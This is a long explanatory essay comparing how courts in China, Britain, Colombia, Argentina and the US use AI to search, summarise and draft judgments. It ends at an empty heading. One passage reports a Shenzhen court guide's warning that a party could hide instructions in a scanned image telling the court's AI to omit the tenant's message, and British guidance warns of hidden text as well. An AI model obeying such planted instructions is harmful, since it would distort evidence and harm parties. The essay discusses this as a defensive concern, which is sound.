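The warnings also change the data used to generate later warnings. If sentences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 months, and judges move every flagged sentence to the nearest edge of the permitted band, the standard deviation falls to about 2.9 months. The next band is then slightly narrower, so smaller departures trigger a warning. The effect is small at first but accumulates, and the growing uniformity will look like agreement among judges even where the warnings produced it.

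Shanghai's courts use broader automatic warnings. According to a tender document from the Shanghai high court, 上海市高级人民法院's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, the city's "digital court" has flagged defects in cases since 2023 to strengthen review and supervision. The next phase is to extend the system from supervising judges to helping them. One planned tool would extract the key elements of a case and let the judge edit them. She could then add the missing motive, which would help if the comparison used her edits.

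Under the 2022 opinions, a warning cannot by itself change a sentence, and the opinions set no penalty for ignoring one. Pressure would come from the people who read the warning. A division head who sees the 12-month sentence can order a similar-case search, and the judge must then report her findings in writing. The 2020 guidance also links these searches to the Supreme People's Court's procedure for resolving inconsistent decisions. A judge can avoid this scrutiny by staying between 14 and 26 months, so the norm can constrain her even if nobody punishes departures.

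### The Shenzhen system

The Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen launched a language-model system in June 2024 that does much more than search. 立法會秘書處's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet from the secretariat of Hong Kong's legislature, describes the system as covering 85 steps across civil, criminal and administrative cases. In a deposit claim, for example, the software would help check whether the claim meets filing standards and turn scanned documents into structured information. Before the hearing, it would analyse the dispute, suggest rules and prepare an outline of questions.

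After the hearing, the judge confirms the key information and chooses the result, and the system helps draft a matching judgment. It also compares the material, flags doubtful points for her to resolve, and monitors the progress of the case. She has to review, correct and decide at every stage.

A judge can confirm a rent amount or a date in seconds, but a message that the software missed will not be among the items to confirm. The court's figures do not show how often judges go back to the attachments.

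In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) found that judges in this court first make an initial decision. The model then writes reasons for it, and the judges revise those reasons into the final judgment. The judges therefore use the model to draft rather than to decide. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last.

In this sequence, a judge who has already chosen €900 will not be anchored by a draft that awards €300. But she loses the chance to test her first impression by writing the reasons herself, and a language model can produce fluent reasons for either sum. That impression is also not entirely her own, because she formed it after reading the software's analysis of the file.

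AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy, also create a new security problem for Chinese judges. *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘 2026), a guide to agents published by the Shenzhen court and three research institutions in May 2026, warns that a party could hide instructions to the software in an image or scanned document. A landlord's photograph of the carpet might contain text, invisible to the judge, instructing the system to leave out the tenant's message. The guide therefore generally bars courts from giving an agent raw case documents before structured extraction. Extraction lowers the risk but adds another step at which relevant information can be lost.

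The guide also forbids "adjudication suggestions" and one-click conclusions. The software should block such requests, and a person must confirm every key decision. The drafters fear that if judges hand over evidence and fact-finding entirely, adjudication will in practice become an automated chain and judges will hold power in name only.

### What the throughput figures show

The court reports large gains. According to the Hong Kong fact sheet, by March 2025 the system had helped judges read files in 170,000 cases and draft 160,000 documents, and the average time to close a case had fallen by 38 days and the appeal rate by 24%. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) reports that preparing a document now takes under five minutes instead of an hour.

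Later figures are even higher. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* the court's claim that judges in the city handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. That is about three cases per working day, or roughly two hours and 40 minutes per case in an eight-hour day, including reading the file, holding the hearing and writing the judgment.

Faster drafting alone probably does not explain the increase from 495 to 744 cases. A judge who handles 495 cases in a 2,000-hour working year has about four hours for each. If every case needs one document and the software saves 55 minutes on it, the judge could handle about 640 cases. Some of that saving was already in the earlier figure, because the system had been running for half of 2024. The other hundred or so cases could reflect faster reading, simpler disputes, longer hours or less careful checking,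 but the court's averages are not enough to separate these explanations.

The fall in appeals is also hard to interpret. Losing parties might appeal less because clearer judgments persuade them to accept the result, or because more uniform judgments convince them that the higher court, which sees the same similar cases, will agree with the lower court. A better test would be to have experienced judges decide a random sample of the cases again without AI, then compare their outcomes with the signed judgments.

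Little of the evidence comes from outside the court. Liu and Li published their study in an academic journal, but Liu Zhuang appears to be the same 刘庄 who later co-drafted the guide with the Shenzhen court. If so, he is less independent than an outside evaluator, though that does not discredit the findings. Zhang and Xu argue that the Shenzhen system exposed a "mechanical consistency", but they did not measure it there. Courts in dozens more Chinese cities will nevertheless introduce the system, according to Zheng.

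### Do AI judges decide cases alone?

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) mentions regional projects in China that offer "robojudges". Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* reports a 2022 statement from the Supreme People's Court that AI has a role in every verdict, but this could mean only that AI suggests a statute or points out a possible error, rather than decides the case.

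*AI technologies integrate into Chinese people's daily lives at an accelerating pace* (Leng, 2025), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a civil hearing in Hangzhou that reached a verdict after 20 minutes, with a language model drafting the judgment. A human judge studied the file beforehand, presided over the hearing, and reviewed and signed the draft. Nothing in the account shows that the model decided the case.

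The 2022 opinions prohibit AI from replacing the judge, and the Shenzhen guide repeats the prohibition for newer systems. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. These primary sources do not support the claim that Chinese courts officially let AI decide alone. They are weaker evidence about daily practice, since a judge can formally comply while signing a plausible draft without going back to the case file.

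### Curbing corruption or moving power

The best argument for these systems is that they check discretion that nobody else supervises. Automatic comparison can cover every judge in a province, which no human inspector could do, and a judge who takes bribes for lenient sentences risks having those sentences stand out from the ones in similar cases.

A careful corrupt judge can still avoid a deviation warning. If he records a lower value for the stolen goods or accepts a doubtful confession, a short sentence will look normal. The warnings are better at catching unusual sentences than false findings of fact. The Shenzhen court's figures count cases, days and appeals, so they are not evidence about corruption either way.

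The argument that power moves from judges to court managers has firmer support, because the official documents provide for this shift. The 2022 opinions make AI output available for supervision, and in Shenzhen the court can build established rules into the software that prepares hearings. Another Shanghai tender document, 上海市高级人民法院's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-技术底座子系统建设项目采购需求*, sets out a plan to centrally manage the prompts that produce case summaries and draft documents. Whoever edits those prompts could influence drafts across the city without speaking to a judge.

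Software companies are a less certain threat. Chen quotes a Chinese law professor who warns of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". A supplier that decides which cases count as similar has some of that power. But the Supreme People's Court is also building its own tools. In November 2024 it introduced a legal language model that *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) describes as the court's first proprietary one. The court's publishing house presented the accompanying platform, which held 320 million pieces of legal data according to China Daily's *SPC launches AI-generated platform to help judges, public* (2024). In-house tools make the courts less dependent on companies and give the top court more influence over the lower ones.

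Courts could keep much of the benefit with less pressure on judges by showing search reports and deviation warnings to the parties. A defendant sentenced to 28 months for theft could then learn that sentences in similar cases averaged 20 months and use that figure on appeal. When courts use the warnings as a management tool, the judge's superiors see the figure, but the defendant may never see it.

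## AI summaries in a British tax tribunal

In August 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, ended a decision with a section on how he had used AI to produce it, although no rule required him to tell the parties. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes it as apparently the first published UK decision of its kind. The headline slightly overstates the judge's account, since he wrote that he had used AI principally to summarise documents.

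### What the judge had to decide

The case, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), involves eleven appeals to the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) over capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake before interest. The taxpayers had asked McNall to make HMRC, the tax authority, hand over more documents, and both sides agreed that he could rule on this without a hearing. He was not yet deciding whether anyone owed the tax.

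McNall had three written submissions from the taxpayers and two from HMRC, with their enclosures. The taxpayers wanted five categories of documents, ranging from old tax returns to HMRC's internal papers. HMRC replied that it had already handed over 417 documents and that parts of the request were a "fishing expedition". McNall concluded that HMRC's search had been inadequate. He ordered a further search for the returns and related forms, narrowed the request for correspondence, and refused the request for internal papers.

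McNall thought the application suited AI because it was a self-contained question of case management and the parties had put their whole positions in writing. He had heard no evidence and did not have to judge anyone's honesty. He also relied on a 2024 practice direction in which the Senior President of Tribunals encouraged judges to make full use of tools that speed up decisions. These are good reasons to try AI here first, since the software could process everything the judge could read, but they do not show that its summaries would be accurate.

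### What he told the parties

McNall almost certainly used Copilot Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that judges can access through their secure accounts. He never states outright which tool he used, but he describes Copilot Chat just before describing his own use. He writes that the judicial guidance of April 2025 "mandated" the tool, but that edition of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) only announced that it was "available". The error is harmless, but a reader cannot tell whether it came from the judge or from an AI summary.

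"The documents" that the judge summarised with AI are presumably the five submissions, though he does not say whether he also gave the software the enclosures. He says he used AI "principally" for these summaries, so he may also have used it in ways he does not name. He did not use it for legal research, and he says that he weighed the arguments and decided the terms of the order entirely himself. He treated the summaries "only as a first-draft" and satisfied himself that they were accurate, but does not explain how. He accepts responsibility for the whole decision.

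One passage suggests that the checking was careful. The taxpayers claimed that HMRC's statement of case, which set out its position in the appeals, left out letters that undermined that position. McNall, who notes elsewhere that he has not seen the statement, writes that it "is said not to refer" to those letters. A summary can easily drop "is said" and present one side's allegation as fact. That error would have mattered because the letters were part of his reason for doubting HMRC's search. The qualification is there either because he checked the summary or because the summary was accurate to begin with.

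### Why a summary lies between research and drafting

A summary gives a judge new text to paste into a decision, which a list of search results does not. In Evans, seven paragraphs set out the taxpayers' request and HMRC's response. They are the obvious place for text that began as a summary, although McNall does not identify any passage as AI-generated.

A summary also determines which facts and arguments the judge sees first. HMRC's figure of 417 documents makes its search look thorough, but the taxpayers pointed out that they held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list, which makes it look careless. A one-page summary could include either fact, or put either one first, and still be accurate. McNall gave more weight to the eight missing documents. A judge who had read the 417 figure first might have been harder to persuade of the taxpayers' point.

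The order of reading therefore matters. If a judge reads the submissions and then has AI summarise them, she already knows what the summary should contain, and the software mostly saves her some writing. If she starts with the summary, it influences what she looks for in the submissions. McNall does not say which he read first, the submissions or the summary.

Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes him explaining that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. A judge with that knowledge can check the output easily, but a judge who wants a summary because she has not yet read the file cannot do so easily.

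Immigration judges are using summaries in ways that come closer to drafting. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes training materials that encourage them to use a restricted version of Copilot to outline cases, summarise the evidence and build timelines. The tool can also list the issues in dispute and use the list to fill in a decision template. If the list leaves out an issue, the template has no heading for it, and the decision may leave it out too. Judges may also ask the AI whether a finished decision covers the evidence and the summaries of submissions. That could catch a forgotten argument, but a check against summaries alone would miss anything they left out.

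The tribunals have strong reasons to want help, because they have a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals and two weeks to deliver a decision after each hearing. But asylum appeals often depend on whether the judge believes the applicant, and McNall thought his case suitable partly because nobody's credibility was in issue. HM Courts and Tribunals Service responds that the tool concentrates on transcribing decisions that judges dictate, and that AI does not help to analyse or balance the evidence, but choosing what goes into a summary of a witness statement involves some analysis.

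### When checking cancels the time saved

Whether an AI summary saves time depends on what the judge compares it with. Suppose a case has 100 pages of submissions and enclosures, and the judge reads a page in two minutes. She needs 200 minutes to read everything and another 90 to write an account of the parties' positions. If an AI summary contains 40 statements, she might need ten minutes to read it, a minute to trace each statement to its source, and ten minutes to make corrections. These numbers are invented to illustrate where the savings come from.

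| Method | Reading the papers | Writing or checking the account | Total | Can reveal omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 minutes | 90 minutes | 290 minutes | Yes |
| AI summary, each statement traced | None beyond the cited passages | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | Rarely |
| AI summary, each statement traced, all papers read | 200 minutes | 60 minutes | 260 minutes | Yes |

A judge who checks the summary only by tracing each statement saves almost four hours, but she will not find what it omits. She has to read the papers to find omissions, and then she saves only half an hour. If tracing a statement takes more than about a minute and 45 seconds, she saves nothing. Page references in the summary would make tracing faster, but they would not help her find missing arguments.

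Any time a summary saves would therefore come mostly from not reading the originals. That may be acceptable for emails about room bookings, but in a dispute over evidence it means the judge has let software determine which evidence she reads.

### The guidance in England and Wales

When McNall wrote his decision, the guidance told judges to check the accuracy of AI output but did not explicitly require them to read the originals. The latest edition, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued in October 2025, adds that judges "must always read the underlying documents" and that AI cannot replace their direct engagement with evidence. Its plain words cover written submissions, although a judge could argue that the point about evidence leaves them out. Under the new rule, a judge can use a summary to find her way around a file or reduce her writing, but she must still read the documents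 herself.

Like the Shenzhen guide, the October edition warns about text that parties hide in documents for software to read. A judge who reads the original will not see the hidden words, but may notice that the summary is oddly favourable to one side.

The guidance lists summarising among the potentially useful tasks, as long as judges make sure the summary is accurate. It does not recommend AI for legal research, because the tools are poor at finding new information that a judge cannot verify independently. The tools may remind her of material she would recognise as correct, but she should then check it against authoritative sources. The guidance also does not recommend AI for legal analysis, because public chatbots do not reason convincingly. The government seems more optimistic about research. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the Ministry of Justice plans to trial AI assistants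 that would analyse case material and conduct legal research for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes.

The guidance keeps the traditional position that judges are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name, but are not generally obliged to tell the parties about the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. McNall cited this rule but chose to explain his use of AI anyway.

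In October 2026 Birss added the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers how the judiciary adopts and supervises AI tools. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. Pilots have covered summaries and chronologies and tested how much human checking the output needs, but Rose gives no results. Publishing how long the checking took would help other courts more than another general commitment to human oversight.

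### Stricter rules in New South Wales and Quebec

Guidelines for judges in New South Wales are stricter and do not allow them to use generative AI to write reasons. If the account of the parties' arguments counts as part of the reasons, a judge there could not use an AI summary as the first draft of that account, which McNall appears to have done.

Quebec's courts have set similar but more detailed limits, after a newspaper reported that a judge's decision cited case law that did not exist. Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* describes guidelines that forbid judges to use generative AI to formulate reasons, analyse facts or interpret which facts are relevant. The last restriction probably rules out most summaries of a disputed file. Judges may still use AI to correct or translate text they have written, or to locate information within specified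 sources.

Allowing AI to locate information but not to summarise it is sensible. In a case like Evans, a judge could ask which letters from 2009 mention a claim for tax relief and then read them. The software might miss one, but she would see the letters it found in their original wording, including every "is said". She would still have to write the account of the parties' positions herself. In the invented example above, that takes 90 minutes, and AI would have saved 30 of them.

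### Whether judges should tell the parties

South Korea expects more openness, at least in criminal cases. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff* quotes guidelines from South Korea's Court Artificial Intelligence Research Society requiring judges to give sufficient information about AI use that significantly affects defendants' rights to a defence. Colombia's guidelines require disclosure in judicial decisions generally, while New Zealand's do not require it of judges.

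The main argument for disclosure is that parties cannot challenge something they do not know about. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals* proposes open justice and contestability as principles for court AI, and secret summaries are hard to reconcile with either. The parties can also check a summary with the least effort. HMRC's lawyers wrote HMRC's submissions, so they could spot a missing argument in a one-page summary within minutes. They would need to see the summary to do this, and McNall did not attach his.

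Opponents of a duty to disclose can point out that judges do not tell parties which paragraphs a clerk drafted or who summarised the file. Courts have instead relied on the finished decision. McNall cites a recent ruling by the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from his tribunal, that a decision, read fairly, must make clear that the judge exercised independent judgment. If a decision ignores an argument, the losing party can appeal on that ground whether a clerk, a chatbot or the judge overlooked it.

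This reply is strong in a single case but weaker across many, because a shared tool can repeat the same omission in every tribunal that uses it. Lawyers would struggle to notice the pattern if they did not know which decisions had involved the tool.

Disclosure might also invite appeals over harmless uses of AI. A taxpayer with millions at stake has a strong incentive to appeal, and even a hopeless application takes a judge time to reject. Under the Upper Tribunal's test, though, the mere use of AI should not be enough to win. A more serious problem is that when disclosure is voluntary, only the judges who disclose their use of AI face these applications. A general duty to disclose would remove that disadvantage.

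The duty to declare AI use need not cover every use. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has proposed a threshold for expert witnesses. According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026), experts would have to declare any AI use that generated or influenced the substantive content of their reports, and give enough information for others to scrutinise it. The council's terms of reference excluded judges, but the same threshold could also be used for them. It would exempt spelling corrections and cover a summary of the parties' arguments.

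## ChatGPT in Colombian and Argentine judgments

In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, put legal questions to ChatGPT and printed both the questions and the answers in his judgment, telling the parties far more about his use of AI than McNall did. The case was an appeal over the health costs of an autistic boy. His mother, whom the courts call Blanca to protect his identity, wanted the family's health insurer to waive its charges for his care and pay for his transport. She was raising him alone and had no steady job.

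Blanca had brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights, and a municipal court had ruled for her on 7 December 2022. Padilla upheld that ruling on 30 January. La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico* quotes him defending ChatGPT on the radio, saying that such tools make it easier to write texts and that the aim was not to replace the judge.

### Why the Constitutional Court let the judgment stand

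Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in August 2024. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024), it questioned whether a judge or a machine had made the decision, and whether the reasons for it came from ChatGPT's hallucinations and biases.

The court noted that Padilla first stated the position he would take, identified the constitutional rules, found a precedent with matching facts, and concluded that the charges were a barrier to the boy's care. He then announced that he would consult ChatGPT 3.5 and copy out its answers. Because the decision and its reasons came before the consultation, the court held that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge and that there was no breach of due process. This also largely settles the doubt about hallucinations, since the decision did not depend on whether ChatGPT's answers were true.

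In this argument, the court inferred the order of events from the order of the paragraphs, but a judge who asked ChatGPT first and then wrote up its answer as his own position could have produced the same document. There is better evidence that ChatGPT did no harm: the municipal court had reached the same result almost eight weeks earlier, and the Constitutional Court mostly confirmed it. The Constitutional Court's main change was to extend free transport, which the municipal court had also limited to therapy sessions, to all the boy's medical appointments.

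The court's reasoning also protects a use of AI that saves no time, because if Padilla had already justified his decision, he did not need ChatGPT's answers. Judges with a backlog want a tool that writes the reasons they would otherwise write themselves, and T-323 gives them less assurance that they may use one.

The court accepted that Padilla had protected the family's privacy by giving ChatGPT no personal data or medical history, but found that he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. When a judge prints ChatGPT's answer, the parties can dispute it, but they still don't know how the judge checked it.

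For future cases, the court laid down twelve principles for judges and their staff:

- transparency, responsibility and privacy
- no substitution of human reasoning, and human control
- seriousness and verification, and prevention of risks
- equality and equity
- ethical regulation, and adherence to good practices and collective standards
- continuous monitoring and adaptation
- suitability

None of the principles covers whether the judge chose the outcome before using ChatGPT, which decided Padilla's case. The closest is the ban on replacing human reasoning with AI, and a judge could breach that even after choosing the outcome.

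The court also gave the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers Colombia's courts, four months to issue guidance on generative AI. The council sent the ruling to judicial staff throughout the country that September with its *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024). Colombia's guidelines now require the disclosure that Padilla made voluntarily.

### A chatbot's reply in an Argentine conviction

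In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. Somebody had broken into a flat through a window and taken 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. The prosecution relied heavily on footage from nearby cameras. A police officer said he recognised the defendant in the footage, and an expert compared the images with photographs of the defendant and his car.

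The defence challenged both pieces of evidence, objecting that it had not been able to verify any formal record of how the police copied the footage, and that the expert's report was dated later than the day notified for the examination. Judge Richeri rejected both objections in point IV of his judgment. He had left a chatbot's reply on the line above that point: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

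The appeal judges noticed the line while examining the reasoning in point IV. The defence had not complained about AI, but in October the judges annulled the conviction on their own initiative. Their ruling, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), was unanimous, though each of the three judges wrote separately.

Richeri was allowed to use AI. Two months before the conviction, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had approved directives in its *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025). They let judges use generative AI for drafts as long as a qualified person reviews the output and no judge delegates a decision to it. The judgment was void because nobody could tell how he had used AI. Judge Carina Estefanía objected that he had not recorded the tool, his instruction to it or his purpose, so neither the parties nor the appeal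 court could trace his reasoning. She derived a duty to record AI use from the general principles of transparency and supervision, but the directives, as she quotes them, do not state that duty explicitly.

Her colleague Martín Zacchino focused on the line's wording. "Re-edited" could mean that the assistant had tidied up Richeri's own text or that it had devised the legal solution. "Without citations" meant that readers could not check his sources. Hernán Dal Verme asked whether the assistant had information about the defendant's earlier conviction, which could have biased its answer on the evidence. He considered reasons of unknown origin to be bare assertion, which provincial law does not accept in place of reasons.

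None of the three judges required proof that the conviction was wrong. They declined to rule on the evidence, partly because a ruling would have given the defendant his first properly reasoned answer from the court meant to review that answer. Point IV falsely described the footage as evidence "presented and reproduced" at the trial, where the prosecution had never played it. Zacchino mentions this only in a footnote, and the annulment did not depend on it.

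The chamber ordered a new trial before a different judge, who could not impose a heavier sentence. It also barred the prosecution from using the retrial to show the footage it had left out. It referred Richeri to the province's highest court, which has disciplinary authority over judges.

### The reversal

That court cancelled the retrial five months later, after the prosecutors challenged the annulment. In the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* (2026), the judges held that a court may annul a judgment only if an irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The AI directives bind judges, but breaching them does not by itself void a judgment. Judges also do not have to account for the materials they used, because their deliberations are secret. An appeal court should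 therefore examine the reasons in the judgment, not how the judge produced them.

This resembles the test of the British Upper Tribunal that McNall cited. A practical reason for it is that a retrial is a heavy burden to impose over a line left in by mistake, and the victims of the robbery would have shared that burden.

But the ruling makes harm from AI very hard to prove. A defendant who suspects that a model rejected his objections must show concrete harm, but he has no right to see the judge's prompts or the model's output. Estefanía pointed out that if Richeri had deleted one line, nobody would have known to investigate. The false statement about the footage, which the Superior Tribunal does not mention, is a more promising ground for appeal, since an appeal court can identify that error without knowing who wrote the sentence.

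In 2026, a court in Azul, in Buenos Aires province, annulled a family court's ruling that rested on false citations, according to Perfil's *Cuando la IA dicta sentencia*. The case was easier because the defect was visible in the ruling itself, so the result would probably have been the same under Chubut's stricter test.

The Superior Tribunal sent the robbery case back to the Esquel chamber for new judges to decide the original appeal. Infobae's *Lo que la inteligencia artificial no puede automatizar* (2026) reported in September that the file had returned there. More than a year after the conviction, the defendant was still waiting for a decision on his appeal. The Superior Tribunal holds that a judge is fully responsible for whatever he signs, but the council that disciplines the province's judges has so far not sanctioned Richeri. Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó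 la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) reports that three lawyers had accused him of failing in his duties and that the council's investigator found no grounds for removal proceedings or any penalty.

### Deciding first and drafting afterwards

T-323 suggests that a judge should decide first and use AI afterwards. Deciding first can show that the judge chose the outcome, but it leaves open whether the judge or the software worked out the reasons. In the Esquel case, Richeri announced the conviction at the end of the trial and said that written reasons would follow. Dal Verme checked the record to see whether the spoken verdict could make up for the defective written reasons, but found only a remark that the two pieces of evidence were valid.

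Scott Schlegel, a judge on a state appeal court in Louisiana, has turned the rule into a written method. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) divides the work into ten phases. In the first, the judge reads the briefs and the record, does preliminary research and settles the direction of the review, all without generative AI. The software then writes a neutral memo that summarises the arguments without drawing conclusions. Next, the judge tests it with questions, such as asking for the strongest argument for the trial court's ruling and the best reply, and records its errors.

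The software may draft the decision only "once a position is set". Schlegel's sample prompt states whether to grant or deny the request and leaves a blank where the judge must fill in the reasons. Later phases cover style, an AI review of the draft, and a human check of every citation and factual statement against the record. The human check would have caught the claim about the camera footage. The remaining two phases are monthly reviews of the results and upkeep of a library of useful prompts.

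Schlegel's method is closer to "read first" than to "decide first", because the judge receives a memo and arguments from AI before taking a final position. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a judge who has already made up her mind may not look hard at the counterarguments. Schlegel limits the workflow to narrower tasks, such as drafting rulings on preliminary questions, and warns that ordinary commercial tools may struggle with large records.

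Xavier Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas who uses AI to build timelines, follows a looser version. He told Wu that he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided, in areas of law he knows particularly well. Knowing the area well may matter more than deciding first, because an expert is more likely to notice a plausible mistake. But he also uses AI before hearings to suggest questions and find weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. In an age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask for any statements that appear discriminatory. The answer, which he would get before deciding anything, could strongly influence whether the case goes to trial.

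| Judge | AI before the decision | AI after the decision | Evidence of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | None mentioned in the judgment | Answers to legal questions | Order of the paragraphs |
| Richeri | Unknown | Unknown, though it at least re-edited point IV | Spoken verdict, without reasons on that point |
| Schlegel | Neutral memo and test questions, once he has read the file | Draft, revision and review | His own written method |
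| Rodriguez | Timelines, questions and searches of the evidence | Sometimes a draft | His own account |

### When writing would have changed the decision

The rule assumes that a judge has finished deciding when she starts to write. Zacchino's opinion in the Esquel case contains a good argument against this. He quotes the Argentine jurist Fernando Díaz Cantón, who holds that the duty to state reasons affects how judges decide. Judges who know they will have to justify a conclusion in writing must reason more explicitly and self-critically from the start. If they know software will supply the justification, some of that pressure disappears even before they use the software.

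Point IV shows what can go wrong. To explain why the missing records had not harmed the defence, a judge has to describe how the court used the footage. If Richeri had written the paragraph from his notes, he might have noticed that nobody had played the footage at the trial, and then asked how far the court could rely on an officer's description of images it had never seen. He might still have convicted. But the problem was most likely to come up at that point, and the finished paragraph does not address it. It is also possible that he wrote the false sentence himself and the assistant only polished it, in which case writing it did not help him notice the problem.

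The blank in Schlegel's prompt preserves part of this test, because a judge who cannot complete the words "for the following reasons" learns that the decision is not ready. Another of his sample prompts removes some of this benefit by telling the software that a passage is too conclusory and asking it to expand the factual basis. This saves typing if the judge has the facts in mind, but otherwise the software is finding support for a conclusion she has already reached. Christopher Patterson, the Florida chief judge, told Wu that once judges have a draft they can "plus it up" with facts, case law or findings. Adding findings to a draft that already contains the outcome reverses the reasoning, because findings are supposed to lead to the outcome.

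AI drafting also makes it easier for a judge to change her mind. A judge who has spent three weeks writing an opinion has a strong reason not to discover that it is wrong, but with AI she can get a draft for the opposite result in a few minutes. None of these judges describes asking for two drafts, but it would be a natural addition to Schlegel's questions. The judge would have to read both with equal care, though the one that matches her first view will probably seem better written.

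### Who can verify the order of events

A dispute over Judge Rodriguez shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish when a judge used AI. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which reviews his decisions, ruled in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a Texas election case. In a footnote reproduced in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* (Zeller, 2026), Judge Edith Jones pointed out that Rodriguez had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI as an adjunct to his work on a case involving Texas election law. "Whether it was this case is uncertain", she wrote, but the public must not come to think that federal judges outsource their judgment to AI tools.

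Zeller, the general counsel of an AI security company, replies that the newspaper article did not support the insinuation. According to the passage he quotes, Rodriguez and his clerks reviewed hundreds of thousands of exhibits and the testimony of more than 70 witnesses, and took ten months to produce a 140-page opinion. Rodriguez then ran the same evidence through an AI tool out of curiosity. Within minutes it drafted findings of fact that had taken his team weeks, although the draft needed some fact-checking.

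Zeller has the better reading of the article, which says that AI was used only after the decision, as a comparison. Jones cites no evidence that AI influenced the decision, and it is unfair to raise that suspicion in a published opinion while admitting that it may concern a different case. But the article's account comes from Rodriguez, through a reporter, and although there is no particular reason to doubt it, the losing side in an election case has no way to confirm it. Jones's footnote therefore still illustrates the difficulty with a rule that depends on whether AI was used before or after the decision, since only the judge's chambers can observe that. The footnote also penalises candour, because Jones would have had nothing to write about if Rodriguez had refused the interview.

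With little effort, judges could make it easier to verify that they reached a decision before using AI to draft it. Before opening a drafting tool, a judge could save a dated note of the outcome and the main reasons, and then keep the tool's log of instructions and replies. The note would show which reasons the judge had before the draft existed, though it would not rule out an earlier consultation on a private phone. In the Esquel case, it might have answered the appeal judges' main question. Under the Superior Tribunal's ruling, however, a judge in Chubut could refuse to show the note to anyone.

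Buenos Aires province may take the opposite approach. La Nueva's *La Corte consulta a jueces para saber cómo abordar el desafío* describes draft rules from the province's highest court that would require its staff to record in the case file when and how they used AI. The record would still depend on staff reporting their use honestly, but a party could compare the entry's date with the date of the decision.

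## A Mississippi court order drafted with AI

On Sunday 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Jackson, Mississippi, issued an order that named plaintiffs who were not in the case. The parties could see from this error that the order was wrong, without a log of AI use. Three months later, Wingate disclosed that a law clerk had used AI on the draft. An appeal court took the case away from him in October 2026.

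The lawsuit, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, concerns House Bill 1193, a state law from April 2025. It bars public schools and colleges from running diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, requiring DEI training or engaging in any of the listed "divisive concepts" about race and sex. A teachers' union, other educators, students and parents sued in June, arguing that the law was too vague to follow and restricted free speech.

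### From the restraining order to the injunction

The plaintiffs first asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that typically lasts at most 28 days. Before granting one, a judge has to weigh whether the plaintiffs are likely to win, whether they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how that harm compares with the harm to the other side, and the public interest. Wingate held a hearing on 24 June and granted the order almost four weeks later.

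Both sides noticed factual errors in the order, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025). On 22 July the state's lawyers asked Judge Wingate to clarify it, and the plaintiffs did not object. The next day he replaced the order and removed the original from the public docket. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports that the new version had a filing stamp of 20 July but a signature dated 22 July. The state then asked him to address the errors and put both versions on the docket. He refused on 1 August, writing that the mistakes were "clerical", that a federal rule let him correct such mistakes, and that "No further explanation is warranted."

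Wingate next considered a preliminary injunction, which would block parts of the law until the case ended. Over two days in early August, he heard from a sociology professor, a doctoral student and a law professor, all called by the plaintiffs. He issued the injunction on 18 August (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025). In the 22-page order, he says he had "revised and corrected" the restraining order but does not say what had been wrong with it. He also adopts the restraining order's analysis "by reference", so any errors left in the corrected version became part of the injunction.

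### The errors and the checks that would have caught them

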